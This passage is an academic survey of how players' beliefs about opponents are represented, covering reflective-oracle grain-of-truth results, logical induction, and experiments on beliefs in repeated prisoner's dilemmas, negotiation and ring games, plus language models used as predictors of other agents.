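Leike and colleagues consider the set of all strategies that a program with access to one particular reflective oracle can carry out. This set includes every ordinary computable strategy, and they show that it also contains a best reply to a prior over the whole set.

1. The programs form a list, and the oracle turns each into a strategy. Ann gives every program on the list a positive weight.
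2. The resulting forecast of Bob's moves, averaged over the list, is itself something that a program with the oracle can produce.
3. Ann can therefore calculate her expected payoff from each action as accurately as she likes, because discounting makes the distant future negligible.
4. She still has to choose the better action. If the two values are equal, more accurate calculation will never reveal this. So she scales payoffs to lie between 0 and 1, writes $V(a)$ and $V(b)$ for the values of the two actions, and constructs a program that outputs 1 with probability
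$$\frac{1 + V(a) - V(b)}{2}.$$
5. She asks the oracle whether this probability exceeds 1/2. If $a$ is better, the answer is yes. If $b$ is better, the answer is no. If they are equally good, the answer may be random, but then either action is a best reply.

Ann's best reply is therefore a program with access to the oracle, and it belongs to the set she started with. Bob can reason about her in the same way.

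Nachbar's theorem doesn't apply because the set is not neutral. It contains strategies that randomise but have no deterministic counterpart in the set. For example, in round $t$ one strategy does the opposite of what program number $t$ on the list would do, and randomises when the oracle's answer is random. Any deterministic program in the set has a number on the list, and in the round with that number it makes a move that this strategy never makes.

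Foster and Young's argument fails for another reason. The possible strategies form a list, and the payoffs have to be computable, so they cannot be changed at random by an arbitrary real amount. The oracle also determines the outputs assigned to programs that never finish, which affects Ann's forecast and can make two actions exactly equal in value. This answers the formal result, but partly by excluding the games that Foster and Young had in mind.

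### Learning when the game is unknown

Kalai and Lehrer's players know their own payoffs. If Ann doesn't know hers, a grain of truth may not be enough. In one example from Leike and colleagues, Ann and Bob play Matching Pennies without knowing what game they are in, or even that there is another player. Ann keeps repeating heads, heads, tails, while Bob always shows heads. Ann wins two rounds in three and Bob one, though each could easily do better. Neither tries anything else, because each has a prior on which any change of strategy very likely leads to losing forever. Their priors give the truth some probability, but they never gather the evidence that would correct their beliefs.

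A different rule, Thompson sampling, makes players explore. Ann draws one hypothesis at random according to her current probabilities, plays the best reply to it for a while, updates her probabilities and draws again. In any computable game, if every player does this, the probability that a player's strategy is within $\varepsilon$ of a best reply tends to 1 for every $\varepsilon$. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), contains the proofs.

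The guarantee compares Ann's strategy only with what she could still achieve. If she draws "Always Cooperate" and defects against Grim, her later play counts as optimal, although her test lost her everything that cooperation would have brought.

### What the 2025 version changes

No program can compute a reflective oracle's answers outright, but Leike and colleagues found a reflective oracle that is limit-computable, meaning that a program can make guesses that converge to each answer. At stage $k$, the program guesses the answers to the first $k$ queries and runs the programs in those queries for $k$ steps. If no extension of its guesses is consistent, it changes earlier ones. For any given amount, it revises each answer by more than that amount only finitely many times, but it cannot determine how close its current guess is. This oracle cannot be used to decide whether programs halt, because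 its random answers conceal that information.

Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, extend the construction from two actions to any finite number. The 2016 paper had stated that Kalai and Lehrer's theorem applied to its players, without proving this or constructing the set of strategies that the proof requires. Wyeth and colleagues do both. They show that one strategy in the set can serve as Ann's forecast for any Bob whose strategy is also in the set. For each strategy in the set, the forecast gives every sequence of moves at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the strategy gives it. Players who use this forecast and choose best replies converge to $\varepsilon$-equilibrium play in any computable repeated game. They don't need to know that the others are Bayesian, which the 2016 paper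 had treated as necessary.

In Matching Pennies, these players therefore come to play as if they were tossing coins, although neither prefers randomising to a deterministic best reply.

The main weakness is still that all players must use the same reflective oracle. Wyeth and colleagues find it hard to see how to justify this for people in general, though they speculate that it might suit members of a common culture. Different reflective oracles can disagree about programs that never finish and about ties, so sharing one means agreeing in advance on how to settle such cases. Nachbar therefore seems partly right that a good deal of coordination must take place before learning starts.

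### Knowing the program but not the output

Ann may have Bob's program and still not know his next move, but a reflective oracle would let her find out at once what any program that finishes will do.

Suppose in a single round with the modified payoffs, Bob's program cooperates exactly when the $2^{200}$th decimal digit of π is less than 7. Ann has read the program and knows that Bob will use it. She should cooperate if she gives his cooperation a probability above 1/2, but she can't calculate the digit in time.

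A type space cannot represent this doubt, because it assumes logical omniscience. Ann is certain which program Bob has, so every state she considers possible contains that program, and the program makes the same move in all of them. She must therefore assign his cooperation a probability of 1 or 0. An analyst could add a state in which the digit is different, but that state would contradict arithmetic.

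### Prices for unproved sentences

*Logical Induction* treats Ann's probabilities as prices in a market. For every sentence, including "Bob's program cooperates", there is a share worth 1 if the sentence is true and 0 if it is false. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, explain that a price of 0.5 means the reasoner will buy or sell shares at that price. Each day, the algorithm does the following:

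1. A theorem prover adds to a list of proved sentences.
2. Traders, which are programs that run in polynomial time, read the prices and decide what to buy and sell. The algorithm considers more traders as the days pass, and limits how much each can lose.
3. The algorithm sets prices at which the traders' combined orders can make almost no profit, whichever unproved sentences turn out to be true.

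A market satisfies the logical induction criterion if no trader of this kind can make unlimited profits without risking unlimited losses. Suppose "Bob's program cooperates" and "Bob's program does not cooperate" are each priced at 0.6. A trader can sell one share of each for a total of 1.2 and will have to pay out exactly 1. If this mispricing continued, the trader's profits would grow without limit, so it must eventually stop in any market that satisfies the criterion.

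Traders can also exploit patterns that nobody has proved. Suppose the market keeps giving probability 1/2 to statements that some faraway digit of π is less than 7, but about 70% of the ones the theorem prover eventually settles are true. A trader could keep buying shares for 0.5 that are worth 0.7 on average. To prevent this, the price of such statements has to approach 0.7, unless some trader finds a better way to predict the digits. Ann could learn this price from earlier digits without having seen Bob play. At 0.7, she expects 2.1 from cooperating and 1.7 from defecting, so she should cooperate.

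Some statements about Bob's program may be impossible to prove or disprove. For example, "Bob's program never defects" could be true but not provable from the axioms. If a market paid out only when a statement was proved, its prices would reflect the chance of finding a proof rather than the chance that the statement is true. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) explains that logical induction avoids this by valuing each trader's shares in every "propositionally consistent world", which is an assignment of true and false to sentences that is consistent with the rules for "and", "or" and "not" and with whatever has been proved so far. A sentence and its negation can then both keep positive prices that add up to 1, even if neither will ever be proved.

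### Guarantees in the limit

Many of these guarantees concern only what happens eventually. If one sentence implies another, the price of the first will in the limit be no higher than that of the second, but it may be higher on any given day. Some results also concern speed. Garrabrant and colleagues report that the prices become accurate faster than the theorem prover finds proofs, so if Bob's programs follow a regular pattern that is slow to prove, Ann can come to expect it before the proofs arrive. But this too holds only after some unknown number of days.

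The criterion therefore guarantees very little about any single decision. An analyst could replace the prices on the first million days with arbitrary numbers, and the market would still satisfy the criterion, because traders could make only a finite profit as a result. If Ann has to choose on day 1,000, she can't tell from the criterion alone whether 0.7 is a sensible price. Kalai and Lehrer's theorem has a similar weakness, but there Ann's prior limits the number of bad forecasts.

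The algorithm is also computable, so Bob can use the strategy that defeats every computable forecasting method. With enough computing time, his program can calculate Ann's price for "Bob cooperates in this round", then cooperate if it is below 1/2 and defect otherwise. Her forecast is then wrong by at least 1/2 every time. This does not violate the criterion, because traders' orders have to change continuously with the price. When the price is very close to 1/2, no trader can switch sharply enough from buying to selling to profit from which side it falls on. A price near 1/2 is no better than a coin toss for predicting Bob's move, even though Ann knows his program in full.

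## Which representation fits the beliefs agents hold

Ann's original prior covered Tit for Tat, Grim and Always Defect, which made the arithmetic simple and are also the strategies people tend to use. In *Strategy Choice in the Infinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Dal Bó and Fréchette (2019) had laboratory subjects specify whole strategies for the repeated game, and these three accounted for most of their choices. How often subjects chose each one depended on the game's parameters.

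These are strategies that people chose for themselves, whereas Ann's prior describes what she expects from Bob. To find out whether people's expectations have the same form, experimenters have to ask people what they expect or infer it from their choices.

### Forecasts of the next move

Aoyagi, Fréchette and Yuksel (2024), in *Beliefs in Repeated Games: An Experiment*, asked subjects for one probability at a time. In the 2022 working version, 302 subjects played a series of repeated prisoner's dilemmas, each with a new, randomly chosen partner. Every game lasted exactly eight rounds for some subjects, while for the others each round had a 7/8 chance of leading to another, for an expected length of eight rounds. After four games, subjects began to state, in every round, the probability that their partner would cooperate, and accurate answers improved their chance of winning extra money.

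The average answers of experienced subjects were close to the actual rate of cooperation. They were off by less than one percentage point over all rounds of the eight-round game, and by two points over the first eight rounds of the open-ended game. Errors were larger in some individual rounds, with subjects 11 points too pessimistic in the first round of the open-ended game and 9.5 points too optimistic in the seventh round of the eight-round game.

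Accurate averages can hide large individual errors, so Aoyagi and colleagues also checked whether each subject could tell if cooperation was unlikely (a probability below 1/3), likely (above 2/3) or in between. In the first round, 73% of answers were in the right category in the eight-round game and 67% in the open-ended game. Subjects did much worse after some rare histories. In the open-ended game, only 29% of answers for the second round were in the right category when the subject had cooperated in the first round and the partner had defected.

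The answers also count against a very simple representation, in which Ann expects Bob to repeat his last move. After seven rounds of mutual cooperation, subjects on average gave cooperation in the eighth round a probability above 95% in the open-ended game and below 60% in the eight-round game. The moves they had seen were identical, so the difference must come from what they knew about the end of the game. Subjects also weren't simply reporting how earlier partners had behaved, since in 58% of cases a subject's first-round forecast differed by more than 20 points from the rate of cooperation they had experienced.

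Forecasts for the eighth and last round also conflict with the assumption, which game theorists often add to a type space, that everyone is certain the others are rational and selfish. Defection is the best action in that round whatever the partner does, so a subject who was certain that her partner was rational and cared only about money would give cooperation probability zero. Subjects expected less cooperation near the end, but their forecasts did not fall to zero. A type space without this assumption can represent their beliefs.

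### From forecasts to strategies

Aoyagi and colleagues then worked backwards from these forecasts to beliefs about strategies. Suppose Ann considers only Always Defect, Always Cooperate and Grim.

1. Before the first round, she gives Bob's cooperation probability 0.6. Always Defect is the only strategy of the three that opens with defection, so she must give it 0.4.
2. In the first round she defects and Bob cooperates, which rules out Always Defect.
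3. She now gives his cooperation probability 0.1. Always Cooperate would cooperate after her defection and Grim would not, so 0.1 is her new probability for Always Cooperate.
4. Before the first round, she must have given Always Cooperate 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 and Grim the remaining 0.54.

If Ann had cooperated in the first round, both remaining strategies would have cooperated in the second, and her answer could not have distinguished between them. Most pairs begin by cooperating, so a single subject rarely provides enough information. Aoyagi and colleagues therefore grouped subjects by which of ten strategies best fitted their own moves, and estimated one set of beliefs for each group. This assumes that subjects update by Bayes' rule and that everyone in a group starts with the same beliefs.

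The table shows the results for the open-ended game. Lenient Grim overlooks a single defection, Tit for Two Tats defects only after two defections in a row, and Suspicious Tit for Tat starts by defecting.

| Strategy | Estimated share of subjects | Average belief about its share |
|---|---|---|
| Tit for Tat | 36% | 14% |
| Grim | 18% | 32% |
| Lenient Grim | 11% | 10% |
| Always Cooperate | 11% | 14% |
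| Tit for Two Tats | 10% | 14% |
| Always Defect | 9% | 14% |
| Suspicious Tit for Tat | 4% | 2% |

The two largest errors concern Tit for Tat and Grim, which behave identically until somebody defects. Subjects rarely see the histories that would correct such an error, and Aoyagi and colleagues use this to explain why different beliefs persist even among experienced players. Ann has the same problem with Bob, and few people seem willing to defect just to learn which strategy the other player is using.

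However, the 32% figure for Grim is uncertain. Nearly half of it comes from people who play Grim themselves, who are estimated to believe that 80% of others do too. That estimate has a standard error of 24 points, and the method assigned only 9% of subjects to this group. Tit for Tat players, who are much more numerous, are estimated to believe that 28% of others play Grim and 25% play Tit for Tat, but the standard errors are about 13 points each, so the data are weak evidence of which strategy they thought more common.

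In the experiment reported in *Observing the Strategies Subjects Identify from Choice Data*, subjects saw records of play in the prisoner's dilemma and built finite-state models to fit them. They identified unconditional strategies, strategies that punish and strategies that count. When several strategies fitted a record equally well, they tended to infer one that punishes, which suggests that people may lean towards Grim in such cases. After unbroken cooperation, a learner that prefers the smallest machine would instead infer Always Cooperate. The human tendency looks safer, but it may stop people from discovering that they could exploit someone.

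In the eight-round game, subjects correctly expected different strategies. The most common ones play Grim up to a fixed round and defect from then on. An estimated 30% of subjects began defecting in round seven, and subjects on average believed that 30% would. Another 22% waited until round eight, and the average belief about their share was 29%. But 8% began in round six, and the average belief about their share was about zero. Starting in round six was the best reply to the strategies that people used.

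A machine that starts defecting in round seven needs seven states to count the rounds, while Grim needs two. So people in this game both used and expected machines far from the simplest available.

### Do people act on their beliefs?

Aoyagi and colleagues estimated strategies and beliefs from separate data, so they could test whether subjects' strategies were good replies to their beliefs. In the open-ended game, groups making up 84% of subjects chose a strategy that was almost exactly the best of the ten, given their estimated beliefs. In the eight-round game, 38% chose an exact best reply, and another 39% chose strategies whose expected earnings were between 86% and 90% of the maximum.

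The exceptions are more informative about representation. In the open-ended game, 11% of subjects played Always Cooperate and were estimated to believe that 80% of others did too. Given that belief, Always Defect was their best reply and Always Cooperate was the worst of the ten strategies. Aoyagi and colleagues suggest that these subjects may care about what their partners receive. If so, a description of them must include what they want, as well as the machine they use and the machines they expect to meet. Concern for what partners receive can hardly explain the 12% of subjects who always defected in the eight-round game. They expected most partners to cooperate for several rounds, so their strategy was also close to the worst reply to their own beliefs.

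Gill and Rosokha (2022), in *Beliefs, Learning, and Personality in the Indefinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, asked subjects directly what strategies they expected others to use. The subjects, 394 students at Purdue University, played 25 repeated games in which each round had a 3/4 chance of leading to another. For each game, they chose one of ten strategies from a menu, and a computer played it out on their screens. In the first and last games, they also estimated what share of the other subjects would choose each strategy. When they made the first estimate, they had practised only against themselves and had not seen how others played.

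Average beliefs in the first game matched actual choices quite well, especially when the payoff from mutual cooperation was high. When it was low, subjects underestimated how many others would open with defection. The 2024 published version reports that beliefs became more accurate with experience.

Individual choices fitted individual beliefs less closely. In the first game, only 25.4% of subjects chose an exact best reply to the beliefs they had stated. A random choice would be a best reply about 10% of the time if exactly one of the ten strategies was best. Gill and Rosokha also counted "good" replies, with a cut-off chosen so that exactly half of the subjects would pass, in line with rates of best reply in simpler experiments. The resulting cut-off was an expected payoff within 3.15% of the best, which shows little except that many subjects who missed the best reply came close to it.

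The gap between 25% and 84% is smaller than it seems. Gill and Rosokha tested individuals before they had any experience of other players. Aoyagi and colleagues tested the pooled beliefs of whole groups after several games and counted near misses as successes. Averaging over a group can cancel out individual members' mistakes.

An agent with an accurate belief may still reply badly. Aoyagi and colleagues mention an experiment by Duffy and others in which subjects knew they were playing against robots that followed Grim, yet many failed to find the best reply. An analyst therefore cannot conclude from a poor choice that the player held a wrong belief.

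Beliefs do predict behaviour. Gill and Rosokha measured each subject's optimism, or how often the subject expected others to cooperate in the first game, on a scale from 0 to 1. Subjects at the top of the scale were about 35 percentage points more likely to open later games with cooperation than those at the bottom, after controlling for the subject's own first choice and what the previous partner did. This is a correlation, and people inclined to cooperate may also tend to expect cooperation from others.

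### Beliefs about what another person wants

A list of machines leaves out what Bob wants, and the exceptions above suggest that his goals matter. In *Simultaneously Modeling Humans' Preferences and their Beliefs about Others' Preferences*, Ficici and Pfeffer (2008) tried to measure beliefs about another person's goals in a negotiation game.

Players moved pieces towards a goal on a board of coloured squares, and moving to a square used up a chip of the same colour. A proposer offered to exchange chips with a responder, who could accept, take a third player's offer or refuse both. Each pair met once, anonymously. The 69 subjects made 536 proposals.

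A generous offer is hard to interpret because the proposer may like to be generous, or may be selfish and think the responder will turn down anything less. In Ficici and Pfeffer's model, the proposer has one pair of weights for her own gain and the responder's, and a second pair that she believes the responder uses. She values an offer at its worth to her multiplied by her estimate of the probability that the responder will accept it.

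Ficici and Pfeffer prove that behaviour can reveal both pairs of weights. When offers are so attractive that the proposer is sure the responder will accept, her beliefs make no difference, so how she ranks these offers shows what she wants. How quickly her valuation changes as acceptance becomes less certain then shows what she believes. The proof assumes that the model has the right form and that one can observe choices over every possible offer. They acknowledge that their model leaves out a third possible reason for generosity, which is that the proposer dislikes risk.

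They fitted several versions to part of the data and tested them on the rest. Each percentage here, converted from their average scores, is the typical probability (a geometric mean) that a version gave to the proposer's actual offer. The percentages are all low because a proposer had between about forty and four hundred possible offers.

| What the model assumes | Typical probability of the actual offer |
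|---|---|
| Proposers choose at random | 0.67% |
| Proposers think responders want what they themselves want | 1.11% |
| Proposers have no explicit beliefs about responders | 1.20% |
| Proposers have correct beliefs | 1.68% |
| Proposers share the same beliefs, right or wrong | 1.69% |
| Different proposers may have different beliefs, right or wrong | 1.71% |

The large improvement in predictions comes from including reasonable beliefs of any kind. Assuming that proposers see responders as copies of themselves gives worse predictions than leaving beliefs out. In the prisoner's dilemma, people tended to overestimate how many others used their own strategy, but that is a much weaker bias than believing that everyone does.

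Ficici and Pfeffer conclude that proposers had slightly incorrect beliefs, which would make the situation misaligned in Guarino and Ziegler's sense. The evidence is thin, since the difference between the last version and the one with correct beliefs has a p-value of 0.07. In a representative run, the fitted model had two kinds of responder. About two thirds cared mainly about their own gain, and the rest cared less about that and more about keeping the proposer from gaining. About 74% of proposers expected the two kinds in nearly equal numbers, while the others expected almost all responders to be of the first kind.

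Of these experiments, this one is the closest to Harsanyi's approach. Each type of proposer has payoffs and a probability distribution over types of responder. But the responders in the model have no beliefs about the proposer, so the hierarchy of beliefs is cut off, as it is in practical interactive POMDPs, in this case after one level.

### Ring games and higher-order beliefs

None of these measurements covers beliefs about beliefs. Aoyagi and colleagues left such questions out to keep their experiment simple, and subjects seem unlikely to give careful answers about what Bob thinks Ann thinks he will do. Terri Kneeland's *Identifying Higher-Order Rationality* (2015) instead infers these higher-order beliefs from subjects' choices.

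Her method uses four players in a ring. Each player's payoff depends on their own action and the next player's, with the first player following the fourth. The fourth player has a dominant action. Subjects play two versions of this game from every position. The versions differ only in the fourth player's payoffs, which make a different action dominant in each.

- In the fourth position, a rational subject takes the dominant action both times.
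- In the third position, the subject's own payoffs are the same in both versions. She has a reason to change her action only if she expects the fourth player to change, which she will if she believes that he is rational.
- In the second position, she has a reason to change only if she also believes that the third player believes that the fourth is rational.
- In the first position, she needs a belief of one level more.

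Kneeland classified 93% of subjects as rational. 71% were rational and believed that others were, 44% also held the second-order belief, and 22% held beliefs of at least the third order. She assumed that people who do not reason to a given level ignore payoffs that matter only at that level. This is weaker than the usual assumption in level-*k* models, which specify exactly what the least sophisticated players do.

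Later work has questioned what it means when a subject stops. Suppose Ann responds to changes in the third position but not in the second. She may be unable to reason any further, which would make her a type of finite depth. Or she may reason further but doubt that Bob expects others to be rational, in which case an ordinary type with an infinite hierarchy describes her. Friedenberg, Kets and Kneeland have argued that limited ability does not explain all of the low levels found in experiments. A ring game therefore measures a person's level of belief in rationality, which may be lower than the level at which they could think.

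The shares of people who reach each level help an analyst decide how much of a type's belief hierarchy to model. If only about a fifth of people reach the third level even in a game designed to make each step clear, predictions that depend on a thirteenth round of elimination, as in the email game, are unlikely to describe most players.

### Programs and language models as predictors

*Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025) treats other agents as short programs and tests how well this predicts their actions. It assumes that much everyday behaviour follows routines, such as waiting for a green light and then going. Its method, ROTE, has a language model write programs that might explain the few actions observed. ROTE then weights the programs by how well they fit those actions and uses the weighted set to forecast the next ones. This is much like Ann updating her prior over machines, except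 that a language model supplies the candidate programs.

ROTE predicted the behaviour of people and artificial agents in simple grid worlds and in a simulated household. In the most favourable comparison, it was 50% more accurate than the baseline. The baselines included language models used without this procedure and behaviour cloning, where a model learns to imitate recorded actions. The result supports using programs to predict routine behaviour from few observations, but it does not show that people store such programs. A driver who wants to avoid a fine and one who stops out of habit both fit the program "wait for the green light, then go", but they might behave differently on an empty road without cameras.

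A language model can predict another agent's moves correctly and still fail to act on the prediction. In *Playing Repeated Games with Large Language Models* (2025), Akata and colleagues had GPT-4, a model from 2023, play a coordination game against a partner who alternated between the two options. GPT-4 kept choosing the option it preferred, although it could predict the alternation when asked. Coordination improved when it had to predict the partner's move before choosing its own. A researcher who saw only its original moves would have concluded that it had not recognised the partner's strategy.

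Correct forecasts don't show how a model produces them either. In Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's code-reading test, the best model did nearly as well without meaningful names, so it probably wasn't relying on a label such as "Grim". It might have traced the code step by step or noticed features that usually go with cooperation. To show that a network represents a strategy, researchers would need to find a pattern of internal activity that corresponds to it, alter that pattern and see the predictions change to match.

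### When several models fit the same answers

The experiments on the prisoner's dilemma seem to favour automata, but most of them gave subjects few other ways to express their beliefs. Gill and Rosokha had subjects state their beliefs as shares across ten listed strategies, so someone who thinks of Bob as greedy but easily frightened would have to translate that into Grim or something similar. Aoyagi and colleagues asked only for forecasts, but they too interpreted the answers using a list of ten strategies. They claim only that subjects' behaviour can be represented by strategies, not that subjects reason in terms of them.

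In both of Aoyagi and colleagues' games, the estimated strategies matched subjects' moves 94% of the time, a fit that the list did not guarantee. But other representations could fit equally well. For example, at least three explanations fit an Ann who gives Bob's cooperation probability 0.6 at first and 0.1 after she has defected. She might have the prior over three machines worked out above. She might instead work out Bob's moves from what she thinks he wants and expects. Or she might have no model of Bob, only a rule of thumb that people rarely cooperate with someone who has just defected.

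Changing the payoffs can help to distinguish a model of Bob's goals from a fixed prior over machines, because only the model of his goals gives Ann a reason to change her forecast of what he will do.

The first game in Gill and Rosokha's experiment comes close to this test, because different groups of subjects faced different payoffs for mutual cooperation and nobody had yet played against anyone else. Subjects expected more cooperation when it paid more, so their beliefs cannot have been a list of machines that stays the same at every payoff. But their expectations changed less than their behaviour did. The share who chose a strategy that opens with defection fell from 68% at the lowest payoff to 30% at the highest.

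These subjects may have worked out what others would want, or they may have assumed that others would do what they themselves would do. Gill and Rosokha think such projection probably played a part. Projection cannot be the whole explanation, because 60% of subjects gave their own strategy a share of 20% or less.
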